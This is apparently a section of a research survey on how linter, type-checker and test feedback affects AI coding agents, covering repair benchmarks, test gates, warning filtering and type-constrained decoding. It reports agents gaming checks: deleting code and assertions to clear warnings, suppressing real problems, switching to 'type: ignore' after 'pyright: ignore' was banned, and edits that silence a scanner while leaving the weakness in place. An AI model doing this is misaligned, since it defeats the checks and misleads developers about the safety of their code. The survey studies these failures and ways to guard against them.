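1. Before each revision, the system searches the program for safeguards. It looks for function names such as `validate_` and `sanitize_`, for code that raises permission errors, and for checks that stand between user input and a sensitive operation such as a database query.
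2. The model writes a new version, with instructions to keep these safeguards.
3. The system runs the tests and Semgrep, limits the size of the change, and checks that the safeguards are still there.
4. If the version fails, the system records the reason and lets the model try again. After repeated failures, it keeps the old version.

The reviewer found more weaknesses in only 2.1% of these chains. The fairest comparison is with the scanner and tests together, at 12.5%. Chen and colleagues don't report this score for each part separately, so the gap could come from the list of safeguards, the size limit or the records of earlier failures. The system also completed only 77% of the tasks, compared with 100% without a gate, so some of its safety may come from making fewer changes.

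The reviewer is a language model and can make mistakes, and the programs averaged only 124 lines. Since the coding model was responding to ordinary requests rather than to warnings, the study doesn't show that warnings make agents delete safeguards.

### How often agents use suppressions

The nearest thing to a measured rate in agents' commits comes from Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*. From 438 pull requests by coding agents, they picked 100 cases with the largest drops in Pylint or Bandit warnings and recorded how the warnings had disappeared. A case could involve several kinds of edit, and the counts add up to 140:

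| Edit | Count |
|---|---|
| Removed code | 42 |
| Removed an assertion | 16 |
| Moved a function elsewhere | 10 |
| Replaced an assertion with a permanent check | 4 |
| Deleted a "TODO" comment | 2 |
| Added a suppression | 1 |
| Other edits, such as reformatting or removing unused imports | 65 |

These counts can't be used to estimate the rate for all commits, because they come from the commits with the largest drops in warnings. That selection favours deletion, since removing a big block of code removes all its warnings at once. Some of the deleted code was probably unused, and the study doesn't show whether the agents had seen the warnings. Moving a function may also just move its warnings to another file.

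Bandit's and mypy's advice on assertions can conflict. Bandit flags assertions because Python skips them in optimised mode, so the safer fix is to replace them with a check that always runs. The agents removed assertions four times as often as they replaced them. Mypy recommends an assertion when a value might be missing, so an agent that follows mypy and then Bandit could add an assertion and then delete it.

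Agents use suppressions far more when their instructions allow it. Joos and colleagues built a system in which an agent running GPT-4.1 mini suppresses the SonarQube warnings it judges to be false alarms and fixes the rest. It judged 304 of 1,000 warnings in Java projects to be false alarms, but a manual check of 100 of these found that 19 were real problems. When it judged a warning to be real, it was right in 186 of 191 checked cases. Pohle's agents, which also had permission to use suppressions, cleared most of their type errors that way.

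Forbidding suppressions in the prompt doesn't always work. In *AI has a clear vendetta against PyRight*, determinedquokka describes asking the agent Kilo Code, running a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, to fix 559 type errors in test files without changing the configuration or adding suppressions. The agent still tried to suppress errors. When a later prompt banned `pyright: ignore`, it used `type: ignore` instead, and stopped only after about four more reminders. It reduced the number of errors to 427. This is one developer's experience with an older model, so it only illustrates the problem.

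There is even less data on configuration changes. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests from agents, or about 7%, changed the files that control a project's automated builds and checks. The study doesn't report how many of those changes loosened a check.

Human developers also suppress warnings, often for reasons other than false alarms. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that false alarms accounted for only a small share of the suppressions in 1,425 Java projects. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppressions of Pylint warnings in 46 Python projects, or about one per 900 lines. In the ten projects the study examined closely, about half of the suppressions no longer hid anything. But an outdated suppression can still hide a new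 problem. Of 1,537 suppressions the study traced over time, 59 may have unintentionally hidden a total of at least 184 later warnings.

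## Is a checker's message better or worse feedback than a failing test?

When a program runs but gives wrong results, a failing test is usually the better feedback. In experiments comparing the two, models repaired more programs after seeing a failing test than after seeing a static checker's warnings. On code from real projects, a linter's report led to fewer repairs than the message "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Compiler messages are useful when code doesn't compile, because no test can run on it, but the program often fails its tests even after the compile errors are gone.

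### One bug, two kinds of feedback

A failing test is direct evidence that the program gave the wrong result, but it covers only one input and may not show where the fault is. A static checker can flag code that no test runs, but the broken rule it reports may not affect what the program does.

This constructed function should take a percentage off a price, but it always takes off 10%:

```
def final_price(price: float, discount: float) -> float:
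    return price * 0.9
```

Pylint reports `Unused argument 'discount'`. A test that asks for 20% off 100 fails because the function returns 90 instead of 80. Here are four edits an agent might try:

| Edit | Pylint's warning | Test | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return price * (1 - discount / 100)` | Gone | Passes | Yes |
| Remove the parameter `discount` | Gone | Fails | No |
| `return price * 0.8` | Remains | Passes | No |
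| `return price - discount` | Gone | Passes | No |

An agent that sees only the warning could stop after removing the parameter, which breaks every call that passes a discount. An agent that sees only the test could stop after hard-coding the 20% discount. Both kinds of feedback together rule out those two edits but not the last edit, which happens to give the right result when the price is 100. A second test, for 10% off 50, would fail with both wrong formulas. Another static checker probably wouldn't help, because nothing in the code shows that `discount` is a percentage.

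### Linter output against a bare message

In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 394 faulty Python functions to repair. Of these, 164 came from HumanEval, a set of short, self-contained tasks, and 230 from CoderEval, which uses functions from open-source projects. The models had one attempt at each function with each of four kinds of feedback:

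- **Failing tests:** the output of the test tool pytest, with the expected results.
- **Linter:** Pylint's output, which the paper calls "compiler feedback".
- **Simulated review:** up to three sentences of advice from GPT-4o-mini.
- **Bare message:** "The code is wrong. Please fix it."

The table shows the share of functions that passed their tests after the repair, averaged over the five models.

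| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 83.5% | 38.5% |
| Linter | 82.2% | 29.4% |
| Bare message | 79.2% | 34.6% |
| Simulated review | 72.4% | 28.6% |

The bare message is almost a control, because every prompt already describes the code as erroneous and the message adds nothing to that. Any difference in results comes from the details in the other kinds of feedback. On project code, failing tests raised the repair rate by four points compared with the bare message, and Pylint's output lowered it by five. All five models did worse with Pylint's output than with the bare message.

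One likely reason is that most of the faults don't break a linter rule. The 394 functions come from a pool of 3,736 faulty programs, 59% of which fail a test's assertion rather than stopping with another error. Pylint may then report only unrelated problems, and the prompt instructs the model to address whatever the feedback mentions. In one printed example, the fault was an extra argument. The model removed it when given test output that identified the mismatch, but when given Pylint's report of unused arguments, it made a partial fix that left the mismatch in place.

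A revised version of the benchmark, from February 2026, has 572 tasks and six kinds of feedback, two of them written by language models in different roles:

| Feedback | Repaired at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 63.6% |
| LLM-Expert | 62.9% |
| Failing tests | 57.9% |
| Bare message | 53.1% |
| Linter (Pylint) | 49.2% |
| LLM-Skilled | 48.8% |

Mixed feedback, which combines several kinds, led to a repair rate 5.7 points higher than failing tests alone. These figures can't show how much of that gain, if any, came from the linter. LLM-Expert feedback alone came within a point of mixed feedback.

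### What the replication confirmed

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated the single-attempt experiment from the first version with two of the five models. For GPT-4o, the four kinds of feedback ranked in the same order as before. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failing tests and the bare message again came first and second, but the linter lost its lead over the simulated review, and the two were almost level. These averages give HumanEval and CoderEval equal weight:

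| Feedback | GPT-4o: original | GPT-4o: replication | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 61.7% | 60.4% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| Bare message | 58.2% | 57.5% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Linter | 55.6% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| Simulated review | 50.1% | 50.2% | 55.8% | 56.0% |

GPT-4o's separate results show that the differences come mainly from project code. On CoderEval, it repaired 42.1% of the functions when given failing tests, 35.7% when given the bare message and 30.8% when given Pylint's output. On HumanEval, the bare message did slightly better than either. Pylint's small advantage on HumanEval in the original experiment therefore looks like chance. That advantage also disappeared in a second experiment in *FeedbackEval*, where the models repaired 79.0% of the HumanEval functions at the first attempt with Pylint's output and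 80.3% with the bare message.

In that second experiment, the models had three attempts, with new feedback of the same kind after each. On HumanEval, failing tests raised the repair rate from 83.0% after one attempt to 89.1% after three, while Pylint's output raised it only from 79.0% to 81.3%. On CoderEval, the repair rate rose about equally with both kinds of feedback, but it was more than ten points lower with Pylint after both the first and third attempts. Lalonde and colleagues couldn't repeat this part because the list of sampled tasks and their tests weren't public. They also didn't test mixed feedback, which the first version doesn't include.

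### The Java extension

Failing tests did not have the same advantage in Java. Lalonde and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make two faulty versions of each of 50 correct programs, one with a logical fault, such as a wrong condition, and one that would not compile. The same model then tried to repair all 100 faulty programs.

| Feedback | Logical faults repaired | Compilation errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
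| Failing tests | 82% | – |
| Message from the Java compiler | – | 94% |
| Bare message | 86% | 92% |
| Simulated review | 74% | 78% |

The gap between failing tests and the bare message is only two programs, so it could easily be chance. The Java tests also gave the model less information because they checked whether a condition was true, and a failure of such a test doesn't normally include the expected and actual values. GPT-4o-mini had made the faults itself, so it may have recognised them easily without feedback.

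The compiler's message was barely more helpful than the bare message, for a similar reason. Syntax errors made up 92% of the compilation errors, and a model can often find those by reading the code. A compiler can still be useful alongside tests, because some repairs of logical faults introduced new compilation errors. Lalonde and colleagues suggest following test feedback with a compiler check.

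### When the message disappears but the program still fails

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written them in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. When a program failed, the model could get feedback and retry up to twice. The table shows what happened to some of the compilation errors. "Partially fixed" means the error disappeared but the program still failed its tests.

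| Compilation error | Not fixed | Partially fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Incompatible parameter types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Missing public class (Java) | 2.2% | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Uninitialised variable | 21.8% | 62.8% | 15.4% |

For six of the ten error types in the full results, the models completely fixed only 12.4% to 15.4% of cases. Across all ten, they partially fixed 53.5% to 83.7%. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference between error types to the edit each one needs. A missing import usually takes one line to fix, but to fix an undeclared variable, the model has to work out how the rest of the program uses it. If a C program uses `total` without declaring it, adding `int total = 0;` removes the compiler error even when `total`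 should hold something else.

These figures measure incomplete repair, not regression. A program that doesn't compile can't pass a test, so every partially fixed program failed both before and after the feedback. The figures also don't distinguish faults that were there from the start from faults the fix introduced. The definition of "partially fixed" may include programs that still don't compile because of a second error.

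The feedback probably explains part of the shortfall. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) describes the dataset behind the study and prints the messages the models received. After a compilation error, the model got the compiler's message, but after a failed test it was told only that the program had compiled but "did not pass the unit tests", without the input or the expected output. A model that added a missing import on its second attempt therefore had little help finding a wrong formula on its third.

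Many of the problems may also have been too hard for these models. The hardest group of problems produced about four times as many compilation errors per problem as the easiest. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, models repaired a far larger share of undefined-name errors.

The models did even worse on programs that compiled but crashed. They completely fixed only 3.6% to 9.9% of the crashes, depending on the type of error, although they received the error message from the failed run. This shows that running the code doesn't always produce enough information for a repair. It doesn't show that a compiler's message is better feedback than a crash report, because the two sets of programs have different faults.

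### Comparisons with a no-feedback baseline

Neither *FeedbackEval* nor its Java extension includes a run without feedback. The bare message comes close, but the model still learns from it that the code has a fault, which an agent usually doesn't know. The study of compilation errors has no comparison group, so some of its repairs might have succeeded simply because the model tried again. The Shplait experiment, which compared type errors with test results, also lacks a baseline without feedback.

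Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, included one. Their agent, built on Meta's Llama models, had to fix 123 real test failures from the company's code. Every run began with the failing test's error output. The experiment varied what the agent saw after each of its edits:

| Feedback after edits | Solved in one run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Steps |
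|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

With static analysis alone, the agent solved about seven more of the 123 tasks than with no feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. With test results alone, it solved about 19 more than with no feedback. With both, it solved about two fewer than with test results alone, so adding static analysis had no measurable benefit for the solve rate. The share of runs with errors along the way did fall from 1.0% to 0.2%, a difference of about one run. Maddila and colleagues take this as a sign that static analysis catches problems the tests miss.

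The comparison also favours test results because the agent could see the tests used to grade it. Passing those tests doesn't guarantee a good patch. Maddila and colleagues added a language model to judge patches before anyone reviewed them, and tested it on 244 of the agent's patches that engineers had rated. The engineers had found only 57 acceptable.

Tests seem to help much less when an agent has to choose them itself. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks, with and without the ability to run the project's code. Without it, Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5.2) solved only 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens. In 54% to 66% of cases, the two agents finished with a single edit, so there was nothing for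 feedback to correct.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to rule out remembered fixes as the explanation. They again found no difference, though the model solved only 10% of the tasks either way. In 81% to 100% of the two commercial agents' failures, depending on the setup, the patch had passed every check the agent chose to run, and only the benchmark's own tests revealed the fault.

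## Which changes to the feedback prevent the damage?

The most dependable remedy is to run the project's tests after every fix and undo any fix that makes a test fail, though this protects only what the tests cover. A harness can also hide old warnings, forward warnings only from rules that the model handles well, or restrict what the model can write. Researchers have measured some of these changes, but none seem to have tested letting a model contest a warning by citing the task it was given.

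### Showing only new warnings

In an old project, an agent can get dozens of warnings unrelated to its task. The harness can hide them, as Hermes does, by checking the file before the edit and subtracting those warnings from the ones it finds afterwards. According to Nous Research, Hermes saves the edit even if it contains errors, and labels the remaining warnings as errors that the edit introduced.

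The subtraction needs a way to tell whether two warnings are the same. Suppose a file has an old warning on line 40 and the agent inserts three lines near the top. The warning is now on line 43, so comparing exact line numbers would make it look new. Deng and colleagues ignore line numbers when they score *LintEval*. Hermes instead works out where each old line has moved and adjusts the old warnings to match. Each method makes a different mistake:

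| Situation | Exact line numbers | No line numbers | Adjusted line numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old warning moves down the file | Shown by mistake | Hidden | Hidden |
| The agent adds a second copy of an old error | Shown | Hidden by mistake | Shown |
| The agent rewrites a flagged line and the old warning remains | Hidden | Hidden | Shown by mistake |

The mistake in the last row matters when the task is to change a flagged line. In the earlier `wait_time` example, the correct edit rewrites the line that triggers the false alarm about `settings.timeout`. The rewritten line has no match in the old file, so the agent would take the false alarm for an error it had introduced.

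A bigger gap is that Hermes compares warnings only for the file that the agent edited, so it misses errors that the edit causes in other files. One of Wynter's pull requests, for example, added a required parameter to a function without updating the calls to it. Hermes wouldn't report the broken calls in other files. If the agent later edited one of those files, the check before that edit would already find the error, and Hermes would hide it as old. The harness could catch such errors by checking the whole project before and after the task and comparing the results.

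An empty list can also mean that no check ran. Hermes uses language servers only inside Git repositories, and it skips many of them in untrusted projects, such as one the agent has just cloned. If a server fails, Hermes falls back to the syntax check without telling the agent, and by default it doesn't try that server again until someone restarts it.

Nous Research doesn't report how often agents succeed with and without the filter, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured. The filter also can't remove false alarms about new code. The models in the BaxBench experiment wrote each server from scratch, so the warning about its network address was always new.

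### Keeping a fix only if the tests still pass

A test gate runs the tests after each fix and discards the fix if it breaks anything. This version also requires the number of warnings to fall:

```
best = the original code
passing = the tests that best passes

repeat up to LIMIT times:
    warnings = the checker's warnings about best
    if there are no warnings: stop
    candidate = the model's revision of best, given the warnings
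    if candidate fails any test in passing: discard it
    else if candidate has as many warnings as best, or more: discard it
    else:
        best = candidate
        passing = the tests that best passes

return best
```

Comparing test results one by one protects the working parts of a program that already fails some tests. The rule in Blyth and colleagues' loop didn't protect them. The harness should run its own copy of the tests, so the agent can't pass by editing them. When the harness discards a fix, it can show the model the failing test, which is usually better evidence of the fault than the original warning.

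In Deng and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4-mini broke 31.7% of the *LintEval* programs. A gate using the benchmark's own tests would have undone all of that damage, but it would also have restored the old warnings in those programs. If the broken programs had as many warnings on average as the others, the overall reduction in warnings would be about 62%, compared with 90.4% among the programs the model didn't break. The real figure would probably be lower, because programs with many warnings broke more often.

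Part of that loss comes from revising everything at once. If a model makes 13 edits and one breaks the program, the gate discards all 13. Smaller batches would keep more of the good edits but take more rounds. Blyth and colleagues got their weakest results with one warning per round.

A gate also depends on how many faults the tests catch. If the model breaks a share g of working programs and the tests catch a share d of those breakages, the share that stays broken is

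g × (1 − d)

At GPT-5.4-mini's breakage rate, tests that catch 90% of the faults would leave 3.2% of the programs broken, and tests that catch half would leave 15.9%. Missed faults can explain why Kadam's loop lowered some models' scores even though it tested every fix before accepting it.

Some damage appears only outside the test environment. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a server that accepts connections only from its own machine fails once someone deploys it. A test on the same machine would pass. Tests also can't protect a new feature that nobody has written tests for, so a separate check for deleted files, like the one in Wynter's experiment, is still useful.

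### Rejecting edits that break the syntax

A harness can apply a much simpler check to each edit. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with a command that replaces a range of lines in a file and runs a linter on the result. If the edit introduces a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the harness discards it, shows the model the error and the code before and after the edit, and prompts it to try again.

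They tested the agent with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench:

| Editing method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Edit command with the syntax gate | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the gate | 15.0% |
| Ordinary shell commands | 10.3% |

The gate's advantage is nine tasks, which could be chance, and today's models are far more capable. But syntax errors are a good choice for automatic rejection. A file with a syntax error can't run, so tasks are unlikely to require one. Rejecting type errors the same way would block correct but unfinished work.

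Rejecting an edit doesn't always lead to a correct one. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after one failure. Difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so the drop doesn't show that the error message confused the model. Repeated failed edits still accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues analysed.

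The same study tested a way to remove stale messages. The harness normally kept the last five tool outputs in full and shortened each older one to a single line. The agent solved 18.0% of the tasks with this setup and 15.0% with the full history. Again the difference is only nine tasks, and the shortening affected all tool output, not just warnings.

Later agents mostly handle edits differently. Hermes keeps an edit that contains errors and reports the errors. A SWE-bench leaderboard now compares models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal Bash environment. OpenOxide's *LSP Diagnostics*, an outside review of several agents' source code, found that the version of Codex it examined had no check after edits and relied on running the code.

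### Forwarding only the warnings a model can fix

A harness can also hold back rules that do more harm than good. Let s be the share of cases in which forwarding a warning leads to a real fix, and b the share in which it breaks a working program. If a fix is worth V and a break costs C, the harness should forward the rule when

s × V > b × C

or, equivalently, when C/V is less than s/b.

In Lunghi and colleagues' results for Semgrep's XML rule, the answer depends on the model. In 99 cases each, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved 30 and broke 2, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 9 and broke 6. The table gives the net benefit per 99 cases, counting each fix as one unit.

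| Cost of a break, relative to the value of a fix | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +28 | +3 |
| 2 | +26 | −3 |
| 10 | +10 | −51 |
| 20 | −10 | −111 |

The harness should forward the rule to DeepSeek as long as the harm from a break is less than 15 times the benefit of a fix. For Qwen2.5-72B, the limit is 1.5 times. In a prototype, where a developer notices a crash at once, a break might do less harm than a security hole. In a payment system with few tests, it could do far more harm.

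DeepSeek's limit of 15 is rough because it is based on only two breaks. The true rate could be as high as about 7%, which would lower the limit to around four. The published counts also omit breaks in programs that were already secure, so both limits are probably too high.

The formula also leaves out changes that clear the warning but leave the program insecure. This happened in 10 of DeepSeek's cases and 17 of Qwen2.5-72B's, nearly twice as many as Qwen2.5-72B really fixed. In some cases, the remaining weakness may be unrelated to the warning. But if it is the one the warning was about, the scanner no longer flags it, so a reviewer is less likely to find it.

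Selecting rules this way could remove most of the damage. These counts combine all the rules in the experiment and then keep only those with a positive net effect for each model:

| Model | Rules forwarded | Solved | Broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | All | 64 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | XML, `eval` and `pickle` | 58 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | All | 15 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | XML | 9 | 6 |

With feedback from only the good rules, DeepSeek would keep nine tenths of its fixes and avoid seven eighths of its breaks. These figures are optimistic because they come from the same cases that were used to identify the good rules. Lunghi and colleagues recommend forwarding feedback only from rules with a local, unambiguous fix, but they didn't run a new experiment with a reduced set. A team could estimate s and b for its own code by running the agent with and without each rule and testing the results. It would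 have to repeat the measurement when it changed models.

### Letting the model contest a warning

Leaving out a rule altogether also hides the cases in which it is right. Lunghi and colleagues suggest making the model either fix each warning or justify the flagged code by citing the specification. They didn't test this. For the BaxBench server, the model's reply might look like this invented record:

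```
rule:     avoid_app_run_with_bad_host
decision: keep the code
reason:   the task requires the server to listen on 0.0.0.0
```

Steering comes closest to testing this proposal, and its instruction to put the task first rarely preserved the required address. That result doesn't rule out the proposal, because Steering didn't ask for a justification and kept deleting the flagged line. A fair test would have to let the line stay once the model had justified it.

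The agents in the systems from Joos and colleagues and from Pohle could also reject warnings, but based on the code rather than a specification. Both systems wrongly rejected some warnings, so someone should review the model's reasons for rejecting a warning.

A harness could catch invented requirements by checking that the cited requirement appears in the task. Checking that the requirement justifies the code is harder. For example, a calculator task requires the program to evaluate the expressions the user types, but it doesn't require `eval`. The specification for the BaxBench servers, however, names the flagged address, so it does conflict with the warning.

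### Limiting the number of attempts

Most repair loops have a limit. Lunghi and colleagues allow five rollbacks per program, and Wynter allows one further repair session. OpenOxide describes a three-round limit in what appears to be Aider's lint-and-fix loop, but this is based on its reading of the code, not on information from the agent's developers.

No experiment here compares different limits, but some results suggest that extra attempts help little. In *LintEval*, three rounds of linter feedback removed more warnings than one but left fewer working programs. In the SWE-agent experiment, successful runs took a median of 12 steps, and unsuccessful ones averaged 21. The agent finished before its budget ran out on 93% of the tasks it solved, compared with 69% of all tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help much. Hard tasks take longer, so these figures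 don't show that stopping sooner would improve the results.

The version the harness returns at the limit also matters. Lunghi and colleagues' adaptation of FDSP returns the version with the fewest warnings instead of the last one. This can favour a broken program, since deleting a feature also removes its warnings. The loop in the pseudocode above returns the last version that passed the gate and leaves any remaining warnings for a person to review.

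A limit can't prevent damage from the first attempt, which is when most of the breakage in *LintEval* occurred.

### Preventing type errors as the model writes

Type-constrained decoding avoids the need for many warnings by preventing the model from writing code with type errors. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a version for a large part of TypeScript. It works as follows:

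1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the harness picks one at random according to those probabilities.
2. A checker tests whether the program so far, with that token added, could still become a complete program without type errors.
3. If it could, the harness keeps the token. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks again.

An ordinary type checker can't do step 2, because it expects a complete program. This simplified version of an example from the paper shows the difference:

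```
const num = Number(text);
return parseInt(num
```

CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but causes a type error because `parseInt` needs a string and `num` is a number. The constrained version searches for operations that lead from a number to a string, finds `num.toString()`, and therefore rejects the comma and allows `.toString()`. The model still chooses among the valid continuations.

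Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. When the models wrote or translated programs, the method reduced compilation errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.9%.

The effect on functional correctness was much smaller, except in repair. These are Pass@1 scores on HumanEval for the smallest model and the one with the highest scores:

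| Task | Gemma 2 2B | With type constraints | Qwen2.5 32B | With type constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program | 29.1% | 30.2% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Translate from Python | 50.2% | 53.9% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Repair a program that doesn't compile | 11.6% | 20.9% | 65.4% | 71.2% |

Across all models and both benchmarks, Pass@1 rose by an average of 3.5% for writing, 5.0% for translation and 37.0% for repair. These are relative gains, so a 3.5% increase from a score of 60% is about two percentage points. Most programs already compiled without the constraints, and a program without type errors can still have the wrong logic.

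The experiment's design also favours the method. Because the checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues used it only on programs that had failed to compile and kept the others unchanged. A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so Pass@1 could not fall. Each failed program also got a second attempt, and some might have compiled that time without any constraints.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found no such gain when it compared type-constrained and unconstrained generation on the same two benchmarks. The constraints reduced type and syntax errors for the weaker models, but unconstrained generation produced more working programs in all but two configurations, where the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that many constrained programs reached the token or time limit before they were complete.

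Mündler and colleagues saw the same problem. In one case, the constraints stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number but didn't lead it to a better approach. It wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding operations to the same expression without finishing it.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable to constraints in general. It proves that they do no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same, and reports that constrained models matched or outperformed unconstrained ones in its tests. Those tests used reasoning problems, with constraints on the format, the validity of the output or the reasoning steps, so they don't show that type constraints work well on programs with a strict token limit.

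Type constraints also made generation 39% slower on HumanEval and 52% slower on MBPP, although a faster implementation could reduce the slowdown. The method needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which is a larger obstacle for most developers because commercial services generally don't provide them. The company running the model would therefore have to build the checker into its own system.
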